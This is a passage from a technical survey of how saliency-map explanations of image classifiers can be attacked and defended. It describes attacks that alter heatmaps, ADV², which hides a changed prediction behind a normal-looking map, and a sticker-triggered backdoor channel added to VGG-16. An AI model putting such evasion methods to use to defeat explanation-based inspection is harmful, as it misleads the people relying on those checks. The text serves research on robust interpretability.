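$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j} \Big( \|\nabla z_j\|_2^2 + C \max(0, \, 1 - |z_j|) \Big)$$

The first term penalises units that respond steeply to the input, and the second penalises sums between −1 and 1. Maximising $r$ directly would be harder, partly because only the unit nearest to flipping would affect each training step.

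The table gives their results for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Training | Accuracy | Median stable radius | Regions occupied by 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With stronger penalty on small sums | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

In the ordinary network, no two test images shared a region. For the median image, changing one well-chosen pixel by about 0.005 was enough to reach a boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps from black to white. The strongest penalty brought an improvement, but the map lost some detail because some regions now contained both 1s and 7s. All images in a region have the same gradient for a given class score, so the map could not distinguish these digits.

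Larger networks have boundaries closer to their inputs. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary and found it roughly inversely proportional to the number of units, though it varied by many orders of magnitude between inputs. An attacker should therefore be able to flip some units easily in a network with millions of them.

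The gradient may change only slightly at the boundary of a stable region, so a short stable radius does not by itself make a map fragile. Radii would have taken too much computation to find for an 18-layer ResNet and photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, so Lee and colleagues measured changes in the gradient directly. They allowed each input number to change by up to 8/256. Their penalty reduced the median change in the gradient by about 6 per cent, both for random changes to the image and for the worst changes a genetic algorithm could find. The much larger regions on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the method would protect maps of ordinary photographs.

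Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, instead limit the change by counting kinks, the points at which a path from the original to the altered image crosses a boundary. If the output stays constant along the path, their theorem states that

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x + \delta)\|^2 \le K \prod_l \|W_l\|_F^2$$

where $K$ is the number of kinks and $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. This bound soon becomes uninformative. No gradient of the network can be longer than the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can never differ by more than twice that product. Once the path crosses four kinks, the theorem adds nothing to this simpler limit.

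### Curvature in softplus networks

A softplus network has no kinks to count, so what matters is how fast the gradient turns. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d_S(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta \, C \, d_S(p, p_0)$$

for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output. The quantities are as follows.

- $n(p)$ is the gradient of the winning class's output at $p$, divided by its own length. This rescaling leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged.
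- $S$ is the surface of equal output, made up of all images that give that output the same value. It resembles a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it.
- $d_S(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images that stays on the surface. If the surface bends a lot, this can be much longer than the straight line between them.
- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, in any direction. Curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular turns as one moves along the surface. With a curvature of 100, it can turn by one radian, about 57 degrees, over a distance of 0.01.
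- $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus bends near zero.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights and on how short the gradient can become nearby.

The proof starts with a single softplus unit, whose slope never exceeds 1 and changes at a rate proportional to $\beta$. Applying the chain rule through all the layers bounds the network's second derivatives by $\beta \tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ is a sum of products of weight norms. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along it divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient has length at least $c$ throughout the neighbourhood, the curvature is therefore at most $\beta \tilde{C} / c$, so $C = \tilde{C}/c$. Integrating this bound along the path gives the theorem.

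The division by $c$ matters in the two-unit example because the maximal curvature occurs where the two units' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, leaving the gradient short. With softplus units and $\beta$ of 10 or more, this curvature is about $15\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the gradient still turns by about 132 degrees in total, but over a shorter and shorter distance. In the limit, the softplus becomes a ReLU and the bound becomes infinite, although the actual change stays finite. The theorem therefore gives no finite guarantee for the original ReLU networks on which Dombrowski and colleagues tested their altered images.

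It is also only an upper limit. High curvature allows the map to change a lot over a short distance, but not every short step along the surface has to change it.

The parameter $\beta$ also does not measure curvature by itself. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) show that a network with a tenth of the $\beta$ can compute the same function if its first-layer weights and all biases except the last layer's are ten times larger, and its last-layer weights are ten times smaller. The two networks have identical gradients everywhere, so $\beta$ indicates stability only in combination with the weights. When the researchers trained networks from scratch with different values of $\beta$, the weights did not compensate in this way, and lower values produced steadier maps.

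The 2020 paper also removes the requirement that the output be constant. If the network's second derivatives have norm at most $H^*$, the gradient can change between two images by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between them, including the straight line. This bound applies to fully connected networks whose activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives.

### GELU, normalisation and attention

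GELU, the usual activation function in transformers, multiplies each sum by a gate, $\text{GELU}(z) = z \, \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of GELU is $\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z)$, which varies with $z$, so almost any change to the image shifts the gradient even if no sum crosses zero. A comparison should therefore measure how far the slopes have moved rather than whether the on/off pattern has changed.

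GELU bends gently, with a second derivative of at most 0.80. A softplus with $\beta$ of about 3.2 has the same maximum, whereas attackers typically use $\beta$ from 10 to 100. With GELU in both units of the example, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) turns the gradient by about 1 degree, compared with 132 degrees for ReLU. However, the GELU version is a different function from the ReLU version, and a trained transformer can regain sharp bends through larger weights.

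A derivation in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* shows how the weights come in. For a single smooth unit $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(z)\,w$ with $z = w \cdot x$, and a change $\delta$ to the image changes it by

$$|H'(z') - H'(z)| \, \|w\| \;\le\; \max|H''| \; |z' - z| \, \|w\| \;\le\; \max|H''| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|\delta\|$$

The weights first turn a change in the image into a change in $z$, and then turn a change in slope back into a change in the map. The middle expression shows that when $z$ changes slightly, the map changes by at most a known multiple of that change. A ReLU has no such multiple at zero. In a deep network the multiple can be very large, so even with smooth units, we need to know its size to judge whether a small activation distance keeps the change in the map small.

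In transformers, layer normalisation and attention can also change the gradient. Layer normalisation rescales a set of activations by their average and spread, so the derivative for one unit depends on the others. Attention weights also depend on the image. Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that the gradient includes extra terms for how all these quantities respond to the input. Their method omits those terms. In a pyramid vision transformer, the sensitivity of the maps was 1.03 with the terms and 1.07 without them, so by this measure the extra terms were not the main source of instability.

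### Averaging along a path

In a ReLU network, the line along which Integrated Gradients averages passes through a series of linear regions, each with a constant gradient $w_k$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) uses this to calculate the attributions exactly, by cutting the line at the boundaries:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_k t_k \, (w_k)_i$$

where $t_k$ is the share of the line that lies in region $k$. If a unit flips just before the end of the line, the new region has a tiny share and the map barely changes.

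How much this helps depends on the direction of the line. In the two-unit example with baseline (0, 0), the second unit is off along the whole line to (1, 1), so the attributions are (1, 0). On the line to (1, 1.01), the unit is on for the second half, and the attributions become (−4, 5.05). This change is about half that in the plain gradient, but it is still large because the line runs almost parallel to the boundary. Without the −0.05, the unit would switch on along the entire line as soon as $x_2$ exceeded $x_1$, and the attributions would jump. The same weakness affects every ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. Multiplying an image by a positive number never switches a unit on or off in such a network, so the gradient is the same along the whole line and Integrated Gradients reduces to Gradient × Input.

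*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no fixed limit on how much the attributions change per unit of change in the image. If no partial derivative exceeds $M$ and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit, the attribution of feature $i$ changes by at most $M + \tfrac{1}{2} R_i L$ per unit, where $R_i$ is the width of that feature's range. The factor of one half arises because the baseline stays fixed when the image moves, so points on the line between them move half as far as the image on average.

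Averaging along the line, as Integrated Gradients does, also helps somewhat against noise. Dombrowski and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range to the CIFAR-10 test images. In an ordinary ReLU network, the mean Pearson correlation between the maps before and after was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.44 for Gradient × Input, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.91 for the version of LRP that uses only positive weights.

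The high figure for LRP is to be expected, because the method takes the sizes of activations into account. In the two-unit example at (1, 1.01), the second unit receives relevance in proportion to its activation, which is 0.05 out of a total of 1.05. The map therefore changes from (1, 0) before the flip to (1, 0.05) after it, as small a change as that in the activations. This does not protect LRP from a determined attacker, since the targeted attack of 2019 reproduced chosen maps for this version of LRP too.

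## Heatmaps built directly from activations: the case of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM depends on the sizes of hidden activations even more directly than the positive-weights version of LRP, because its heatmap is a weighted sum of one layer's activations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image, and the activations of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, or channels, so it produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 activations each. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its features relate most closely to whole objects and still have a position in the image.

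The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$, before the softmax, with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$ in the layer.
2. Average the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, which gives one channel weight $\alpha_k^c$ per channel.
3. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

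$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other classes. In a test of how well the map located the object, keeping the negative values raised the error from about 60 to 75 per cent.

### Which part of the map has changed

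Suppose that an attack changes the feature maps by $\Delta A^k$ and the channel weights by $\Delta \alpha_k$. Before the removal of negative values, the heatmap changes by exactly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \, \Delta A^k \;+\; \sum_k \Delta\alpha_k \, A^k \;+\; \sum_k \Delta\alpha_k \, \Delta A^k$$

The first sum comes from the activations alone and the second from the channel weights alone. The third is non-zero only if both have changed in the same channel.

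In many networks, including ResNet-50, the last two sums are always zero for an input attack, provided the map explains the same class before and after. These networks have only two steps between the last feature maps and the class scores. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a linear layer combines the averages using output weights $w_k^c$:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

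The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to any activation in channel $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$, so the channel weight is also $w_k^c / Z$ for every image. Selvaraju and colleagues use this result to show that Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which uses the output weights directly. Because the channel weights don't depend on the image, an input attack on such a network can change the heatmap only by changing the activations.

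Because the channel weights are constant, the map cannot jump when a unit switches on, as the plain gradient does. At each position, the map changes by at most the Euclidean distance that the activations there have moved, multiplied by the length of the vector of channel weights. However, software that rescales every map to the same maximum can magnify changes in a faint one.

This guarantee does not hold for VGG-16. Its feature maps pass through several fully connected layers with ReLUs, so the channel weights depend on which ReLUs are active and change abruptly when one switches on or off.

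### The same score from a different place

A channel with two positions can show how an attack moves the heatmap without changing the class score. If its activations are (4, 0) and its output weight is 1, the average activation is 2, and so is the score. The channel's Grad-CAM weight is one half, so the heatmap is (2, 0).

Now suppose an altered image changes the activations to (0, 4). The average and the score are still 2, but the heatmap is now (0, 2), so all the importance has moved to the other position. Even if the network had a thousand classes, all their scores would stay the same, because the linear layer receives only the average.

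The activations at the feature map have moved by 141 per cent of their original length, and both units have flipped. The pooled activations at the next layer have not changed. A researcher who measured only the pooled activations would wrongly conclude that the heatmap had changed while the network's internal state had not.

The pooling step leaves plenty of room for such changes, since each channel's 49 activations on a 7 × 7 grid can move in 48 independent directions without altering their average. However, before negative values are removed, the heatmap sums to the class score, so an attack that keeps the score constant can only redistribute importance between positions. The example also doesn't show that an imperceptible change to a photograph could move a strong activation across the image.

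### Changing the prediction but not the map

Selvaraju and colleagues originally presented Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial noise. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, and found that the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. But they had not designed the attack to change the maps, and a user would normally see the map for "airliner", the predicted class.

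Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested an attacker who targets both the prediction and the map. Their attack, ADV², has the opposite aim to an explanation attack. It changes the prediction while keeping the heatmap close to the original, so that a person who inspects heatmaps to detect tampering sees nothing unusual. For a target class $t$ and a target map $m$, usually the map of the unaltered image, the attacker solves

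$$\min_x \; -\log p_t(x) + \lambda \, \|E(x) - m\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with $\epsilon = 0.031$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to start with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack on the prediction and only then add the term for the map.

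An appendix gives the results for Grad-CAM:

| Attack | Success in changing the prediction | Mean confidence in the target class | $L_1$ distance from original map | $L_2$ distance from original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| ADV² | 100% | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

ADV² thus removed about two thirds of the change in the map that would have revealed the ordinary attack, and its effect on the prediction was almost as strong.

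Zhang and colleagues remark that the gradient of the channel weights with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot use it to decide which pixels to change. The optimisation still works because the activations have useful gradients. To attack the plain gradient, however, Zhang and colleagues had to smooth the ReLU, as other attackers do.

The channel weights differ between the two maps only because the predicted class has changed from "dog" to "airliner", which replaces one set of output weights with another. The attacker must find activations that, combined with the new weights, reproduce the original map. ADV² therefore belongs in the cell of the earlier table where the activations change and the explanation stays close.

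An attacker can also make the map look unlike the original. In another test on ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues used randomly placed rectangles and circles as target maps for CAM. The resulting maps differed from these shapes by 0.04 on average and from the original maps by 0.50, and the attack on the prediction again succeeded every time.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, restrict the attacker to a square patch in one corner, covering about 8 per cent of the image. Any change in the prediction must then come from the patch, so an accurate map should highlight it. They train the patch both to produce a chosen class and to keep Grad-CAM's importance scores low in that corner.

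| Network | Share of heatmap in patch, ordinary attack | Share of heatmap in patch, hidden attack | Success of hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 93.6% |

A uniform map would put 8.2 per cent of its total in the patch, so Grad-CAM highlights the hidden patches no more than any other part of the image. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction.

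Because ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 both end in global average pooling and a linear layer, the map's total equals the score of the chosen class. Most of the positive evidence lies outside the corner, so the patch must have changed activations elsewhere in the grid. It can do this because each activation in the last convolutional layer responds to a large part of the image, not just to the pixels beneath it. The heatmap correctly locates the evidence within that layer, but stretching the grid over the photograph wrongly suggests that the evidence came from the pixels underneath.

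An attacker who changes the prediction cannot keep every class's map steady. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove this for methods such as CAM, whose scores add up to the class score. If $I_c$ is the map for class $c$, and the attack changes the prediction from $y$ to $y'$, then

$$\|I_y(x') - I_y(x)\|_1 + \|I_{y'}(x') - I_{y'}(x)\|_1 \;\ge\; S_y(x) - S_{y'}(x)$$

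The right-hand side is the lead of class $y$ over $y'$ in the original image. To make $y'$ overtake $y$, an attack must change the two scores by a combined amount at least as large as that lead, and each map's total must change with its score. In examples from Boopathy and colleagues, an attack that hid the change in the true class's map altered the target class's map even more than an ordinary attack did. Comparing both classes' maps for the original and attacked images would therefore expose ADV² in principle. The bound applies to maps that keep their negative values and original scale, which displayed heatmaps usually lose. It also doesn't protect against explanation attacks, which leave the prediction unchanged.

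### A hidden channel that draws the heatmap

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, alter the model instead of the image. They add one channel to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, fill it with the picture they want Grad-CAM to show, and give it such a large channel weight that it dominates the other 512. The rest of the design prevents the new channel from affecting the prediction. They do this in four ways.

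- **Flat map.** The new filter ignores the image and outputs 100 everywhere. It connects to every unit in the next layer with a weight of 100, and a lower bias in each unit cancels the effect. Gradients do not depend on a bias that merely offsets a constant, so Grad-CAM registers the strong connection but not the cancellation.
- **Fixed picture.** The design is the same, except that the new channel contains a smiley face.
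- **Semi-random map.** A small side network with random weights computes the new channel from the image, so the map varies between images and looks less suspicious. A sawtooth function of the new channel then adds the same small amount to every class score. This amount never exceeds 0.01, but the function's slope is 100 almost everywhere, which makes the channel weight large.
- **Backdoor.** The side network outputs zero unless the image contains a particular smiley sticker. Without a sticker, the heatmap is the normal one. With a sticker, it points at the sticker.

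The table shows results on the ImageNet validation images, on which the original network has an accuracy of 71.592 per cent. The distances are $L_1$ distances between maps scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Technique | Activations in the new channel | Accuracy | Distance from chosen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | the same for all images and positions | 71.594% | 0.005 |
| Fixed picture | the same for all images | 71.594% | 0.011 |
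| Semi-random map | different for each image | 71.592% | 0.059 |
| Backdoor, no sticker | zero | 71.592% | 0.000 |
| Backdoor, with stickers | large at the stickers | 69.048% | 0.00006 |

The stickers reduced the original network's accuracy to 69.048 per cent as well, so the backdoor itself caused no loss of accuracy. Viering and colleagues attribute the tiny differences in accuracy for the first two techniques to rounding.

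In all four techniques, the activations and channel weights of the original 512 channels stay the same, apart from rounding. If we treat the new channel as having zero activations and zero weight before the attack, the whole change in the map falls into the third sum of the decomposition, because the new channel affects the map only when both its activations and its weight are large. For the backdoor, we can also compare two images in the altered network, one with the sticker and one without. The channel weight is large for both, so the change in the map comes from the activations alone.

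The first two techniques change the map but not the function that the network computes. Grad-CAM therefore violates Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, which the plain gradient satisfies. Grad-CAM starts from an internal layer, so its result depends on how the network arrives at its output. Viering and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who inspects the architecture could discover the additions. They expect that an attacker could hide similar manipulations in the spare capacity of an unmodified architecture, but they did not test this.

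### Subtracting what all classes share

An attacker can add the sawtooth function to every class score without changing the predicted probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The heatmap can still change, because Grad-CAM explains one score at a time and that score's gradient includes the gradient of the added function.

Adding a second channel with activations (0, 4) to the two-position example shows this. Suppose class $a$ has output weights of 1 and 0 for the two channels, and class $b$ has weights of 0 and 0. The map for class $a$ is (2, 0). Adding 3 to the second channel's weight for both classes raises the scores from 2 and 0 to 8 and 6 and changes the map for class $a$ to (2, 6), while the probabilities and activations stay the same. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this kind of shift for CAM methods in general. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving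 Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a broader result for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, showing that any picture can be added to the maps of every class without changing the prediction.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modify a trained VGG19. They add up the activations at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer, multiply the sum by 10, and add the result to every class score. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but in their examples the Grad-CAM map moves from a soccer ball or a dog to the upper-left corner. The feature maps are identical before and after, so the change comes entirely from the channel weights. It is unclear why the map moves to the corner, because averaging the gradients over positions should raise all channel weights equally,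 which would favour places with high total activation, wherever they are. When Lerma and Lucas computed the gradients from the softmax probabilities instead of the scores, the modification did not change the maps.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose another remedy. They replace the class score in the first step of Grad-CAM with its lead over the average of the other $C - 1$ classes:

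$$\Delta^c = S_c - \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \ne c} S_j$$

The subtraction cancels anything added equally to all scores. In the example, the map for $a$ is (2, 0) both before and after the change in weights. The subtraction would also defeat the sawtooth function and the backdoor of Viering and colleagues. It would not generally defeat their flat map or fixed picture, because the large connection in those designs passes through the fully connected layers and reaches different classes with different strengths.

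Piland and colleagues tested the remedy against a network trained to produce misleading maps. The training rewards both correct classification and a map that highlights the border of the image. For a 7 × 7 map, the target marks 28 of the 49 positions, all near the edges. Training for misleading maps did not reduce accuracy in a task with seven classes of real and fake irises. Networks trained this way reached 97.7 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for networks trained to highlight the regions that people had marked as relevant.

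They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks towards the misleading target for one pass through the data and compared the maps before and after on 5,000 images. The table gives the mean squared difference, with maps scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ is a variant that weights positions individually using higher-order derivatives. EigenCAM shows the main pattern in the activations and uses no class score.

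| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |

DiffGradCAM reduced the change by between half and five sixths on three networks but did not help on ConvNeXt. On ordinary networks, replacing Grad-CAM with DiffGradCAM barely changed the maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. But Grad-CAM++ resisted the fine-tuning about as well on the same three networks without subtracting anything, so shared changes in the scores may not be the only reason for Grad-CAM's weakness. An attacker who knew about the subtraction could also train the network to manipulate the DiffGradCAM map directly.

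Fine-tuning can change both the activations and the channel weights. EigenCAM has no channel weights derived from gradients, and on the first three networks its maps changed much less than Grad-CAM's. This suggests that changes in the channel weights caused much of the change in Grad-CAM's maps. On ConvNeXt, EigenCAM's maps changed more. The evidence is indirect, because EigenCAM reduces hundreds of channels to a single pattern and can miss other changes in the activations.

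Setpal and Liu object that DiffGradCAM has no clear theoretical link to the prediction, because Grad-CAM's values do not generally add up to the class score. They subtract HiResCAM maps instead. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient rather than by an average gradient, and the differences between its maps for two classes fully determine the probabilities. In networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree before negative values are removed, so the objection matters mainly for networks like VGG-16.

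An input attack can still move the activations with either kind of subtraction. When the first channel changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4), the difference between the maps for $a$ and $b$ moves to the other position, as the original map does.

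## Defences that smooth the explanation and defences that change the network

A defence can compute the saliency map differently without changing the network, or it can train a network whose maps are harder to manipulate. If changing only the attribution step undoes an attack, the attack probably relied on that step. When retraining undoes an attack, it is harder to tell why, because new weights change both the activations and the gradients.

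### Computing the map on a smoothed copy

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing in 2019. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the saliency map comes from a copy with the same weights and softplus units in place of the ReLUs. A β of about 1 worked well. The method is motivated by their curvature theorem, which limits how much the map's direction can change. A smaller β lowers that limit.

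In the two-unit example, the ReLU gradient jumps from (1, 0) at the input (1, 1) to (−9, 10) at (1, 1.01). With β = 1, the copy's gradients at these inputs are about (−4.1, 4.9) and (−4.4, 5.1), which differ in direction by only a quarter of a degree. The map is now stable, but it lies about halfway between the two ReLU gradients rather than back at (1, 0).

SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and for a single unit Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent. For $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$ and noise $\epsilon$ from a bell-shaped logistic distribution along the direction of $w$,

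$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \text{softplus}_{\beta / \|w\|}(w \cdot x)$$

At each noisy copy of the image, the gradient is $w$ if the unit is on and zero if it is off. The average gradient is therefore $w$ times the probability that the unit is on, and for logistic noise this probability equals the slope of the softplus. The noise closely resembles Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$, so a lower β corresponds to stronger noise. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where the only evidence is that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. β-smoothing takes much less computation, because it needs one forward and one backward pass while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

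Wang and colleagues prove a related result for SmoothGrad in one-layer ReLU networks. They compare an image's smoothed map with that of the nearest image the network labels differently. If the gradient never becomes too short, their upper bound on the difference between the maps is proportional to $1/\sigma$.

### What a recovered map can prove

Dombrowski and colleagues applied β-smoothing to images they had already manipulated. As they lowered β, the original maps reappeared for all the attribution methods they had attacked. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. This suggests that the attacks exploited sharp local bends in the network's function and left its broader behaviour around the image largely intact.

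It does not prove that the original network's activations did not change, because the softplus copy has different activations. A softplus exceeds the ReLU by up to $\log 2 / \beta$, or 0.69 for β = 1. At (1, 1) in the two-unit example, replacing ReLU with softplus changes the activations from (1, 0) to (1.31, 0.67) and nearly doubles the output. In a deep network, these differences can accumulate across layers.

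Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of an explanation. Results from Mehrpanah and colleagues support this objection. When they put smoother activation functions into a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance level. The damage may depend on β and the architecture, since a vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 67 to 59 per cent. Anyone using β-smoothing should at least check that the smoothed network still makes the same prediction as the original.

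SmoothGrad keeps the original units, but its noise may disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes, so some of the recovery could occur in the activations. Satkiewicz and colleagues avoided both problems by smoothing only the backward pass, but they did not test this method against optimised attacks.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images per method with β = 0.8. For every attribution method, the manipulated smoothed maps resembled their targets less than the manipulated unsmoothed maps did, and SmoothGrad gave about as much protection. The attacker had exact second derivatives, so missing gradients cannot explain the improvement. But for five of the six methods, the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for less than half as many steps as those on unsmoothed maps, so part of the improvement may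 come from a weaker attack, although the attacks on smoothed maps changed the images at least about as much.

### Averaging several attribution methods

Rieger and Hansen leave the network unchanged and average three maps: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and the positive-weights version of LRP. They first scale each map so that its scores sum to one.

The defence relies on attacks against one explanation method transferring poorly to others. On VGG-16, Rieger and Hansen altered 100 images to manipulate the guided backpropagation map, then computed LRP maps for the same images. For most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target. This is cleaner evidence than β-smoothing provides, because both maps come from the same network with the same activations, so the difference between them must arise in the attribution step. The activations may still have moved in ways that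 affect guided backpropagation more than LRP.

Rieger and Hansen also tested attacks on the average itself. The table shows how much closer each attack brought the map to its target, so 0 would mean the attack failed completely. The average did not include Integrated Gradients.

| Map under attack | Rise in Pearson correlation | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change in image |
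|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

Averaging helps, but a rise of 0.54 is still a considerable success for the attacker. The attack on the average also changed the images least, so a more aggressive attacker might have done better. In another test, the attacker tried to remove all importance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The average map kept 14 per cent of the square's original importance, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for the single methods.

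The theoretical case for averaging assumes that a true map $\hat{E}$ exists. For $J$ maps $E_j$ with average $\bar{E}$,

$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J} \sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the average map's squared error is at most the mean squared error of the individual maps. The best single method may be more accurate than the average. The identity also does not limit an attacker who moves all the maps together. Rieger and Hansen designed the defence only for input attacks, and noted that an earlier attack on the network's weights had transferred to all the methods considered.

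### Training a less curved network

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues turned to the network itself. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, which determine how fast the gradient changes with the image. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, they prove that

$$\|H\|_F \le s_2\, N_L \sum_{m=1}^{L} s_1^{L+m-2}\, N_m$$

where $N_m$ is the product of the weight norms of the first $m$ layers, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are upper limits on the size of the activation function's first and second derivatives.

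The bound suggests two ways to make maps steadier. Weight decay reduces the norms by shrinking the weights a little at every training step. Training with softplus units reduces $s_2$, which equals $\beta/4$. Unlike β-smoothing, the second method uses the same softplus network for predictions and maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues also penalise the Hessian directly, by adding $\zeta \|H\|_F^2$ for each training image to the loss. Computing the norm exactly would take one backward pass per input number. They instead draw a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries and use the identity

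$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|Hv\|^2\big]$$

They compute $Hv$ by differentiating $v \cdot \nabla g$, which takes one more backward pass. A single random vector gave a relative error of about 6 per cent.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of these measures. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

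| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no defence | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| Softplus, β = 10, Hessian penalty $10^{-6}$, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.2% | 0.73 |

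Moderate versions of all three measures thus did not reduce accuracy. The combination in the last row also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' softplus networks with β = 10 and no weight decay, a Hessian penalty of $10^{-5}$ reduced the average Hessian norm from 504 to 8.5, while the average weight norm fell only from 30 to 21. Lowering β from 10 to 1 instead reduced the Hessian norm to 59 and hardly changed the weights. Smaller weights would limit how far the activations can move, so large gains without much smaller weights suggest that these defences mainly reduce how strongly the gradient magnifies that movement. This evidence is indirect, because weight norms are a crude guide to how far activations move. Weight decay could both limit the movement and reduce how strongly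 the gradient magnifies it.

### Defences under deliberate attack

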